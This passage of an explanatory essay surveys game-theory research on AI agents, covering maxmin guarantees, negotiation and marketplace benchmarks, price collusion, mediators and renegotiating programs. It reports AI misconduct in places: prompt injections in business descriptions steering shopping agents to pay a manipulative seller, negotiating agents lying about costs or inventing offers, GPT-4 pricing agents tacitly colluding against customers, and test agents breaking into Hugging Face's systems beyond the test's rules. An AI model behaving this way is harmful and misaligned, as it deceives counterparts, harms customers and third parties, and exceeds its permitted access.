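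GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did badly in two harder tests. In one, an adversary saw the model's probabilities in each round and assigned a loss of 10 to the action the model favoured and 0 to the other. This is a form of matching pennies. An agent that chooses each action with probability 0.5 loses 5 on average, which is the best it can guarantee, while one that puts 0.7 on either action loses 7 on average. Any uneven choice leaves the agent below its maxmin payoff. Park and colleagues could not rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret doesn't measure this shortfall, though, because even an agent that always chose evenly could have high regret if the adversary assigned the loss to the same action every round.

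In the other test, the action with the lower loss alternated from round to round, with some noise in the losses. After the early rounds, each action's loss was between 9 and 10 half the time and small the other half, so choosing by coin toss would have lost slightly less than 5 a round on average. Again, Park and colleagues could not rule out regret that grew in proportion to the number of rounds, which in this test would mean that the models did worse than a coin toss.

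They then trained small models to minimise regret directly, and these models succeeded in both tests. A follow-up, *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026), extends the training to swap regret, a stronger measure. Keeping swap regret low limits what a manipulative opponent can gain. The follow-up also reports that language models without such training still struggle with simple tasks of this kind. The theory covers a single-layer model, which is far simpler than any commercial system.

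### Calculating a safe strategy

In zero-sum games, a measure called exploitability shows directly how much a strategy fails to guarantee. If the two players use strategies x and y, and u is the first player's payoff, their exploitability is

max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

Let v be the value of the game. The first term exceeds v by the amount that y falls short of guaranteeing the second player's floor, and the second term is below v by the amount that x falls short of guaranteeing the first player's floor. Exploitability is therefore the sum of the two shortfalls, each measured against the strategy's worst-case opponent.

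In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, payoff tables of random numbers and asked it for both players' strategies. They counted a game as a success if the best of four answers had a combined shortfall below a fifth of the range between the highest and lowest payoffs. The table shows the success rates on 50 games of each size.

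| Method | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B without extra training | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Equal probabilities for all actions | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| The single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on solved 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |

The untrained model did worse than a rule that ignores mixed strategies and picks the action with the best worst-case payoff. The model answered textbook games perfectly, which suggests it had memorized their solutions. Showing it three solved examples lowered its success rate on 2 × 2 games from 34% to 10%.

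These results use the best of four answers, but a deployed agent has to act on one, so its results would be worse. However, exploitability assumes the most damaging opponent, and an agent may earn more against an ordinary one. An agent that can run code could also avoid the problem by solving a linear programme for the exact answer.

An agent must follow the right probabilities as well as know them. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that language models struggle to follow them, and that their choices in a version of matching pennies changed when researchers gave them an almost identical problem in different words. In ordinary matching pennies, an agent that plays heads with probability p can guarantee only −|2p − 1|. An agent that means to play heads half the time but plays it 60% of the time lowers its guaranteed payoff from 0 to −0.2.

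A language model given a tool that draws random numbers may not use it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested this in matching pennies with unequal payoffs. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions in one setting but only 7% in two others, and its action frequencies were off by 19 percentage points on average. In ordinary matching pennies, errors of that size would lower the guaranteed payoff by 0.38 on average.

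To test whether an opponent could earn more than its equilibrium payoff, the study split each model's replies into two halves. It used one half to find the opponent's best action and the other to measure that action's payoff, so that chance patterns would not count as gains. Against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Against Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In a game that isn't zero-sum, the opponent's gain doesn't show how much the model lost.

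### Copies of one model

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves. The copies could not communicate, but each knew the other ran the same model. Each gave a probability for every action. The study scored the two agents' joint payoff on a scale where 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium (one in which both use the same strategy), and −1 is the worst joint outcome.

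Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all seven kinds of game, and Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of them. Several smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5 in games where both agents gain by choosing different actions.

In those games, a joint score can show whether either agent fell below its floor, though it doesn't in general. In the simplest version, each agent gets 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match, and the symmetric equilibrium gives each agent exactly its floor of 1/2. Any score below 0 then means at least one agent got less than its floor, and a score of −0.5 means the two averaged 1/4. The study used less regular payoffs, so these figures only illustrate the size of the shortfall. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that copies given the same information tend to reason to the same action. A model that answered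 "half and half" between the two actions would have avoided this.

In Chicken, most scores were close to 0 and the lowest was −0.21. With the payoffs used earlier for two agents sharing a machine, the joint payoff is 3 at the symmetric equilibrium and 0 at the worst outcome, so a score of −0.21 means a joint payoff of about 2.4. The two agents' floors add up to 2, so this score doesn't show that either agent fell below its floor.

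An agent that scores high against a copy of itself can also be at risk against other opponents. To score above 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents must sometimes cooperate, which is never a best response in a single round. Cooperating raises their scores here because the copy cooperates too. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that cooperates half the time averages 0.5 against a constant defector, which is half its floor. Sinishaw and colleagues did not pair different models, so their results don't show whether the models would recognise a constant defector.

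An agent that cooperates in a longer game may still be best-responding, since the folk theorem allows for cooperative equilibria. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds that language-model agents tend to cooperate when a game has several rounds and isn't zero-sum. Most models can best-respond if the prompt tells them to and gives them the payoff function. The results depend on the prompt and the model, so a developer can't assume that an agent will best-respond without being told to.

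*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives two conditions under which agents would come to best-respond without special training. They must update their beliefs about the others in line with the evidence, and their play must approach a best response to those beliefs. In an infinitely repeated game, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, which would give each of them at least nearly its maxmin payoff from then on. The theorem doesn't cover their losses before that point. It also applies only to models that meet both conditions, and according to the paper, language-model agents don't in general maximise expected payoff.

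### Bargaining when either side can walk away

Negotiations provide clearer evidence, because the floor is easy to calculate. An agent that may walk away can always secure what it would have without a deal. The other agent can hold it to that amount by refusing every offer, so the walk-away payoff is its maxmin value. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, gives the rule that a negotiator should not accept a deal worth less to it than walking away. If walking away means no gain and no loss, a buyer falls below its floor by paying more than the item is worth to it, and a seller by selling below cost.

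In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of cars, electronics and real estate. Each model acted as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products and five budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers prompted buyers to reject any price above their budget and sellers never to sell below cost. Negotiations could last up to 30 rounds.

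| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

These are shares of all negotiations, including those where the buyer's budget was at least the retail price. Buyers overspent only at the three lower budgets. Each budget accounts for a fifth of the negotiations, so Qwen2.5-7B must have overspent in about 20% of those at the lower three, and o3 in about 4.6%.

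The lowest budget was 80% of the seller's cost, so no price suited both agents. For example, a Toyota Camry in the data set has an estimated cost of $21,596, so the lowest budget for it was about $17,277. At any price between the budget and the cost, the buyer overspends and the seller loses money, so both fall below their floors. The agents should have ended these negotiations without a deal. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of them. o4-mini sold below cost only at this budget, so its overall rate of 0.31% implies a rate of about 1.6% here.

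These agents had been told their limits and clearly instructed to respect them. Zhu and colleagues blame limited numerical reasoning and occasional failures to follow instructions. In the theorem's terms, this is poor play, because refusing the deal would have given them a higher payoff against any opponent.

A buyer's budget can differ from what the item is worth to it. The highest budget was 20% above the retail price, and some buyers with that budget paid more than retail, usually after they revealed their budget at the seller's request and the seller based its price on it. Suppose the buyer of the Camry values it at its full budget of $32,394 and could get it elsewhere at the retail price. Walking away and buying elsewhere would then gain it $5,399. If it pays this seller $30,000, it gains only $2,394, which is below its floor even though it stayed within budget. The DeepSeek models,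 GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way.

A weak agent can also get more than its maxmin payoff and still get a bad deal. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that ended in a sale for every pairing they examined, using DeepSeek-R1 against itself as the baseline. The average price fell by 7% to 14% when GPT-3.5 or one of the two Qwen models replaced it as seller, and rose by 1% to 2% when one of them replaced it as buyer. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price.

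More recent models still make some of these mistakes. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer accepted a price of 55 for an item worth 41.4 to it. In the accompanying text, Sonnet first called the gain positive, then calculated it as −13.6 and concluded that it should reject the offer, but it had submitted an acceptance. An experimental safeguard blocked the trade, so both agents got zero, which was their floor. Sonnet also tried to accept other losing offers, even though it knew its own value or cost. These examples don't show how often current models make this error.

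*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining over supply contracts in which one side has private information. More capable models were more reliable at avoiding contracts worth less to them than no deal, and achieved more of the possible joint gain.

Agents may also lie about their limits. *Who Should Know What?* reports a false claim about the seller's cost in a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models invented alternative offers to strengthen their position, o4-mini most often. Such lies can reduce the other agent's gain, but they can't push that agent below its floor if it knows what the deal is worth to it and compares the price with that value. A lie about the item's quality is more dangerous because it can distort this comparison.

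Some agents give up much of their gain even when no one deceives them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, GPT-4o agents and statistical agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The statistical agents gained the most. The GPT-4o agents could match people's total gains by making concessions that others were likely to accept, but an opponent could learn to exploit this habit.

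### A simulated marketplace

In a marketplace, an agent must also find a seller and check that the goods are right. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for orders. The experiments used invented restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Its gain from a purchase is

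value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Buying nothing gives 0, so the floor is 0. If the items cost $10 on average, a suitable order at that price gains $10, while an order that lacks one required feature loses the full $10.

Bansal and colleagues report the customers' total gain, which doesn't show how many of them lost money. Suppose that 100 customers each buy at most one order, and that an order costs $10 and is worth $20 if suitable and nothing if not. The highest possible total gain is then $1,000. A total of $600 could mean that 60 customers bought suitable orders and 40 bought nothing, so nobody fell below the floor. It could also mean that 80 bought suitable orders and 20 bought unsuitable ones. No more than 20 customers can have lost money, because each unsuitable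 order lowers the total by $20 from its maximum.

In the best results, the customer's agent received the three best-matching businesses directly, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total. By the same reasoning, at 95% of that total, at most two of the 100 customers in the example could have lost money.

Agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and worse still when the search returned a longer list. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The larger losses could mean that many customers fell below their maxmin payoff, or that many missed a good purchase.

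Qwen3-14B showed the clearest sign of direct losses. In the seven runs that the researchers examined by hand, the problems included ending a search without paying, which leaves the customer at its floor, and making far too many purchases with no basis for choosing them. The customer loses the full price of each unsuitable purchase.

The researchers also let businesses use their descriptions to try to manipulate customers' agents. The descriptions contained false awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and two kinds of prompt injection, which is text written to look like instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted well, though Gemini showed some weakness to the stronger injection. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the manipulative business.

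This experiment counted payments rather than customers' gains. A customer whose agent is fooled by a false award ends up below its floor only if the order is unsuitable or costs more than it is worth to the customer, so the rate of successful manipulation doesn't measure how often agents fell below their floors.

Every model tended to take the first proposal. They chose the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o chose it every time in some tests. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better price. A customer whose agent never compares offers may pay too much and still get more than its maxmin payoff. If the agent also fails to check whether the first offer meets the customer's requirements, the customer can lose everything it paid.

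### How far older results carry over

Failure rates measured on older models such as Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-3.5 probably overstate how often a current leading model would accept a losing deal. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models negotiated better, with a correlation of 0.93 between negotiation scores and scores on a standard test of knowledge. Among six sizes of the same Qwen model, larger ones also got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

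But a better negotiator can still break its limits more often. o3 was the best negotiator overall, yet as a buyer it exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. This may be partly because GPT-4o-mini closed few deals of any kind, although o3 also closed fewer than average. Across six models, Zhu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of −0.67 between negotiating ability and an index of errors that combined overspending, selling below cost, overpaying and failing to end a negotiation.

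Performance also depends on the kind of game. The two leading models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested did much better than the smaller ones in Chicken and in games where agents must choose different actions from each other, but only slightly better, or even worse, in some games where agents gain by matching or contributing to a common good. A model's improvement in one kind of game may therefore not carry over to another. Among the smaller models, size didn't predict performance.

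*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) tested language models as firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were no longer recent when the paper was published. GPT-4, the oldest of the three, settled on the equilibrium most reliably and in the fewest periods, but with only three runs per model, the difference may be due to chance.

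## What the floor leaves unprotected in a deployment, and how it can be raised

If agents stop making the mistakes described above and settle into an equilibrium, each gets at least its maxmin value, but its principal may still fare badly. The maxmin value can be very low. The guarantee also holds only on average, applies to the agent's objective rather than the principal's, and covers only the agents in the game.

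### How low the floor can be

A buying agent that can only accept or refuse offers has a floor of $0, because it can refuse every offer and lose nothing. Suppose its principal also connects it to an account holding $5,000, and the services it deals with can charge that account without further approval. Those services could empty the account whatever the agent does, so its floor is now −$5,000. Better bargaining can't raise this floor, because it depends on what the agent's permissions let others do.

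If the services have no reason to empty the account, the agent will usually earn far more than its floor. But as with the harm action, they could threaten to empty it without ever doing so. A principal that leaves this option out of the payoff table will calculate a floor that is too high.

### Rare losses and averages

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always pays 1, or a risky one that pays 3 with probability 0.99 and −197 with probability 0.01. The risky action also averages 1 (2.97 − 1.97), so both actions secure the same maxmin value and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. If the agent takes the risky action 100 times, it has a 63% chance of losing 197 at least once. A loss that size would bankrupt a principal with reserves of 100.

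The principal can address this by making the payoffs reflect how serious the loss is. If bankruptcy counts as −400, the risky action averages −1.03 and only the safe action secures 1. But the principal has to anticipate the loss and assign it a number. A principal could instead forbid any action that might lose more than a set amount, but in some games every action carries that risk. In matching pennies, for example, an agent loses half the time however well it plays.

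### An agent with the wrong objective

Suppose a developer gives a buying agent a reward of 1 for any purchase and 0 otherwise. The item is worth 10 to the principal, and the seller can ask any price up to 15. The agent's best response is to accept every price, so the seller asks for 15. In this equilibrium, the agent gets 1, the most it can get, while the principal loses 5. The principal could have secured 0 by not buying.

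Principals may also deliberately give their agents an objective that differs from their own. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* distinguishes how much a principal loses from delay from how patient the prompt tells its agent to be. In its experiments, the prompted patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains, and the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. A patient agent can win better terms, but it can also bargain for too long. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay used up 21% to 34% of the highest possible joint gain.

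For example, suppose a contract is worth 10 to a principal today and each round of delay costs the principal 4. Its agent, which treats delay as free, holds out for three rounds and wins terms worth 11. The agent records a payoff of 11, but the principal's payoff is 11 − 12 = −1, which is worse than walking away at the start.

### Choosing an agent is also a game

*Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats the choice of agents as a game between principals, as the earlier post on multipolar deployment did. Each principal picks from a menu of models, prompts and tools, and its payoff is net of its agent's cost.

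Leaving costs aside, let v be the principal's maxmin value in the game the agents play, measured by the principal's own payoffs. If the menu includes an agent that plays the maxmin strategy for those payoffs, the principal gets at least v in every equilibrium among the principals. The maxmin agent would average at least v for the principal whatever agents the others deployed, provided those agents could not predict its random draws. In equilibrium, the principal's chosen agent does at least as well for it as any other on the menu, so the principal gets at least v.

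This argument holds whatever the chosen agent's objective is, because it compares the principal's payoffs, not the agent's. In the earlier example, a principal would not keep an agent that accepts every price if it could deploy one that refuses any price above 10. If the maxmin agent costs c more to run than the chosen agent, the guarantee falls to v − c.

The guarantee can fail if the menu lacks an agent that secures the floor. Suppose that in Chicken, where the floor is 1, vendors sell only two agents, one that always goes and another that goes 90% of the time. The second does better against either agent, so both principals choose it. They then collide 81% of the time and average 0.38 each, well below the 1 that a simple program that always yields would have secured.

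Principals must also know how the available agents would perform against one another. A firm that chooses an agent by its score on a general benchmark may not be best-responding.

### Everyone at the floor, with something better available

Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two principals deploy agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second principal can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. In the table, the first principal chooses the column and the second chooses the row, with the first principal's payoff listed first.

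| | First uses strong | First uses cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Second uses strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Second uses cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Second uses strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Second uses cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first principal always does better with the cheap model, and the second always does better with the cheap model and the tool. The only equilibrium therefore gives each principal 3.90, exactly its floor. Both would get more if they used strong models without the tool, but neither would stick to that arrangement.

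If a platform bans the tool, both principals still choose the cheap model and get 4.62 and 3.85. The ban raises the first principal's floor from 3.90 to 4.62 and lowers the second's from 3.90 to 3.85. In general, removing an action can never lower the other agents' floors or raise the floor of the agent that loses it. Here the first principal could pay the second 0.10 to accept the ban, leaving both better off than before.

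### People who are not players

The theorem guarantees an agent at least its maxmin payoff because the agent could switch to its maxmin strategy. Someone who lives beside a road where delivery robots compete for space has no strategy to switch to. One could add this person to the game as a player with a single action, but their maxmin payoff would be the worst outcome the robots could cause, so the theorem would guarantee them nothing better than that.

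Customers have slightly more protection, because they can refuse to buy. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to avoid competing. They soon charged more than the one-round equilibrium price. With one of two ordinary prompts, their joint profits came close to those of a monopolist.

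Fewer than 1% of the sentences in the agents' written plans mentioned price wars, but most of those expressed a wish to avoid one. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset earlier runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning against a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. A 2026 revision of the paper also reports high prices with the newer GPT-5.2. High prices can be an equilibrium of the repeated game for the same reason that cooperation can be one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the agents cooperate at their customers' expense.

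In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning at its lowest setting. When all four sellers ran Anthropic's model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. The figure was 72% for Google's model and 24% for DeepSeek's. Sellers running OpenAI's model captured none of it, because they often charged more than a monopolist would and lost too many sales. Mixing the models did not reliably lower profits, although markets with one seller running each model were less profitable than single-model markets were on average.

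Lee's demand formula shows how little the right to refuse to buy may be worth. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from 1.7% at the competitive price of 1.33 to 23.7% at the monopoly price of 2.05. In this type of model, the average customer's gain over buying nothing is −0.25 times the natural logarithm of that share, so it falls from 1.02 to 0.36. Customers therefore lose 0.66 on average, though none falls below the floor of 0, while the four sellers together gain only 0.48 per customer.

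How a firm deploys its pricing agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that set a price every period after seeing their rivals' full price history could keep prices high. When agents instead saw only a summary of their own profits and periodically chose probabilities for different prices, they moved towards the competitive price when facing each other.

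Bichler and colleagues also note that the kind of regret a learning algorithm minimises affects how well customers are protected from high prices. In any correlated equilibrium of this market, a seller's profit margin is at most one step on the list of allowed prices, so two sellers with low swap regret compete prices down almost to cost. Coarse correlated equilibria allow higher prices, so low ordinary regret does not guarantee customers prices near cost.

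Competition between AI sellers can also favour customers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated sellers who, like car mechanics, know better than the customer what the customer needs. Competition often pushed prices down to between 2.7 and 4.7, compared with about 5.2 to 5.8 in an earlier experiment with people. Sellers often earned more than customers there, but among the AI agents, customers gained more than sellers in all but two conditions. This happened even though self-interested AI sellers often cheated at almost every opportunity.

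A customer's own agent can leave the customer open to exploitation. In the simulations of *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a platform and its sellers learned, without any agreement between them, to exploit a shopping agent's preference for products at the top of a list. The shopping agent was a simplified model fitted to measurements of real ones. Only removing the agent's biases eliminated the harm to customers. People without an agent risk paying fees that agents avoid. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which, as booking bots spread, airlines earned add-on fees only from human customers.

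Agents can also harm people and organisations that have no dealings with them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was not part of the test, and the test's designers had not meant to allow the break-in. A payoff table based on the test's intended rules would have omitted both the company and the break-in.

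### Exit rights

The simplest way to raise an agent's floor is to let it leave. If leaving gives it a payoff of o whatever the others do, its floor is at least o, and so is its payoff in every equilibrium. In the repeated game with the harm action, a patient extortionist can hold its victim to 0. If the victim could leave for good and get 0.5 a round elsewhere, it would leave rather than accept 0.

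An exit option protects an agent only if the other agents can't block or punish its exit, such as by continuing to charge its account. A principal that can't guarantee this can limit how much the agent can lose. For example, giving the buying agent a prepaid balance of $50 raises its floor from −5,000 to −50.

Economists who design auctions and other mechanisms often impose a participation constraint, which requires that each participant expect at least what it would get by staying out. Azar and colleagues apply the same idea to delegation, assuming that an agent will normally let someone else act for it only if it is guaranteed at least what it could secure alone.

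One agent's right to leave can lower another's floor. If a supplier can walk out halfway through a project and cause the buyer a loss of 3, the buyer must include that possibility when working out its floor, much like the "trick" action. Exit can also weaken cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation when the discount factor is at least 1/3. If a defector can instead leave and get 2.5 a round with new partners, the same formula gives a threshold of (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5) = 2/3, so agents must be more patient to cooperate.

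### Promised payments

Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a mediator that changes the outcome by promising a payment it never has to make. Two principals choose whether their agents will negotiate in free text or in a structured format. The first principal gets 5 and the second gets 3 if both choose free text, these payoffs are swapped if both choose the structured format, and each loses 2 if they choose differently. Each principal's floor is 11/12, or about 0.92.

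The mediator promises to pay the first principal 6 if it chooses free text and the second principal does not. Free text now gives the first principal 5 or 4, depending on the second principal's choice, while the structured format gives it −2 or 3. Its floor rises to 4, and it will choose free text. The second principal then does best by choosing free text too, so the mediator pays nothing.

This works only if the mediator can observe the choices and has enough money or authority for the principals to believe the promise. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that open-source and decentralised systems often have nobody in that position. The promise also favours the first principal. The second principal's floor is still 0.92, and it gets 3 instead of the 5 it would have received in the other equilibrium.

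### Mediators that act for several agents

A mediator can also raise floors by choosing actions for several agents at once. Suppose three agents each pick 0 or 1, and each gets a payoff of 1 for each other agent that makes the same choice. An agent acting alone can secure an average of 1 by choosing at random. A mediator acting for two of them can toss a coin in secret and have both pick 0 on heads and 1 on tails. The two always match each other, and each matches the third agent half the time, so each averages 1.5 whatever the third agent does.

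In Azar and colleagues' general result, each client's target is its minmax value against independent opponents. They use an imaginary game to prove that a mediator can guarantee every client its target. They subtract each client's target from its payoffs, so a client exactly on target gets 0. In the imaginary game, the outsider chooses an action and names one client. The named client gets its adjusted payoff, the outsider gets the negative of that amount, and the other clients get 0.

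1. The imaginary game has a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone randomises independently.
2. Each client gets at least 0 in it, because it best-responds to independent opponents whenever the outsider names it.
3. The outsider therefore gets at most 0. Since it also best-responds, no choice of action and client would give it more than 0.
4. If the mediator has its clients play the same strategies in the real game, every client averages at least its target, whatever the outsider does.

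This guarantee also concerns average payoffs. In a version of the example where each agent gets 1 for every other agent that chooses differently, the mediator has its two clients choose differently from each other and tosses a coin to decide which picks 0. Each client again averages 1.5, but in every round one gets 2 and the other gets 1. Azar and colleagues show that in some games no mediator can protect the worse-off client in each round as well as it protects each client's average.

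The mediator also needs to know its clients' payoffs. Given a list of targets, a computer can efficiently check whether the mediator can guarantee them all and, if so, find a strategy that does. The targets in the theorem are hard to calculate, but in symmetric games the mediator can reach them without calculating them.

A more serious objection is that a mediator can coordinate its clients in ways that hurt everyone else. A mediator that sets prices for competing sellers may raise all their floors, but it is also running a cartel. Its clients also have to trust it not to favour one of them over another.

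### Renegotiation between transparent agents

Agents that can read each other's programs may be able to avoid the worst outcomes without a mediator. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that renegotiate when their demands conflict. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents play that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of two parties that would go to war over territory but could instead hold a lottery for it, with each party's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war.

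In the 2024 paper's main example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three time slots for their principals to meet. The first slot gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives each of them 1. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. Each principal's floor is 3/7, but if each expects the other's program to concede, both may submit programs that accept only their own favourite slot, and both then get 0.

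A renegotiating program adds three steps:

1. It works out what would happen if every program followed its default behaviour.
2. If some other outcome would be better for one principal and worse for none, each program names a set of improvements it would accept. The set may depend on how the other programs choose theirs.
3. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Otherwise, the programs follow their defaults.

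DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no principal has a reason to reject programs that together guarantee it at least its payoff from its least preferred Pareto-efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, this payoff is 1. The first principal can safely add the third slot to its set because the second principal would get only 1 from that slot, the same as it would get from the first principal's favourite. The offer therefore gives the second principal no new reason to refuse that favourite, though an offer worth more than 1 to it might.

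The proof makes several assumptions:

- The principals choose their programs independently, and none can influence the others by committing first.
- Each program can check what the others would do, including how they would have responded to a different program.
- The principals know one another's payoffs.
- No principal expects the others to bargain harder because its program offers to renegotiate in this way.
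- A principal that is indifferent between a larger and a smaller set of acceptable outcomes chooses the larger one.

The guarantee doesn't require the principals to have correct beliefs about which programs the others will submit, so it also covers cases where they are not in a Nash equilibrium. But it can't be made stronger under these assumptions, even with many rounds of renegotiation, because each principal may concede very little if it believes that the other is about to concede nearly everything.

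The guarantee does not always exceed the floor. The table compares them in games from earlier sections.

| Game | Floor | Payoff in the least preferred efficient outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 3/7 | 1 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with the harm action | −5 | 0 |

In Chicken, renegotiation prevents a collision between two agents that each expected the other to yield. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, it guarantees an agent less than the agent can secure by defecting, because the outcome where the agent cooperates and the other defects is efficient. When the harm action is added, renegotiation rules out mutual harm but guarantees only a payoff of 0, which is what the extortionist's victim got.

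The assumption about how other agents react may not hold. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni accepts that an opponent might bargain harder against any program it recognises as willing to renegotiate, and says that the published procedure needs reworking because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. It is also unclear whether real AI systems could verify what another system would have done in a different situation.

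Making conflict less harmful to agents can also encourage them to demand more. Suppose the first principal thinks the second will insist on its own favourite slot with probability q, and otherwise accept the first principal's favourite. Without renegotiation, the first principal's expected payoff is 3(1 − q) from insisting and q from giving in, so it should give in if q is above 3/4. If renegotiation turns every mismatch into a meeting at the third slot, its expected payoff is 3 − 2q from insisting and 1 from giving in, so insisting is at least as good whatever q is. If both principals insist, they get 1 each, for a total of 2, whereas the total would have been 4 if one of them had given in.

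DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they are insured. One solution he considers is to renegotiate only with an agent that would have made the same demands if its partner had refused to renegotiate. He also discusses surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal cares slightly more about something harmless that its principal does not value than about what the principal does value. Others then have reason to threaten the harmless thing, so the principal loses little if they carry out the threat. A partner might find it easier to verify this change of goals than to verify a prediction about what the agent would have done otherwise.

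*Cooperative Oracles*, a post on a research forum, describes a procedure based on fairness. Each agent specifies the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, and the procedure picks a Pareto-efficient outcome from those that all the agents accept. In one example, two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. For every unit it gets below 1.1, it allows the other 0.1 less. These demands are incompatible, but the agents still get about 0.77 each, well above their floor of 0.

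The post requires each agent to have an acceptable response to anything the others might do. In a two-player game, an agent therefore can't reject every outcome that gives it only its maxmin value, because the other agent may be able to keep it from getting more.
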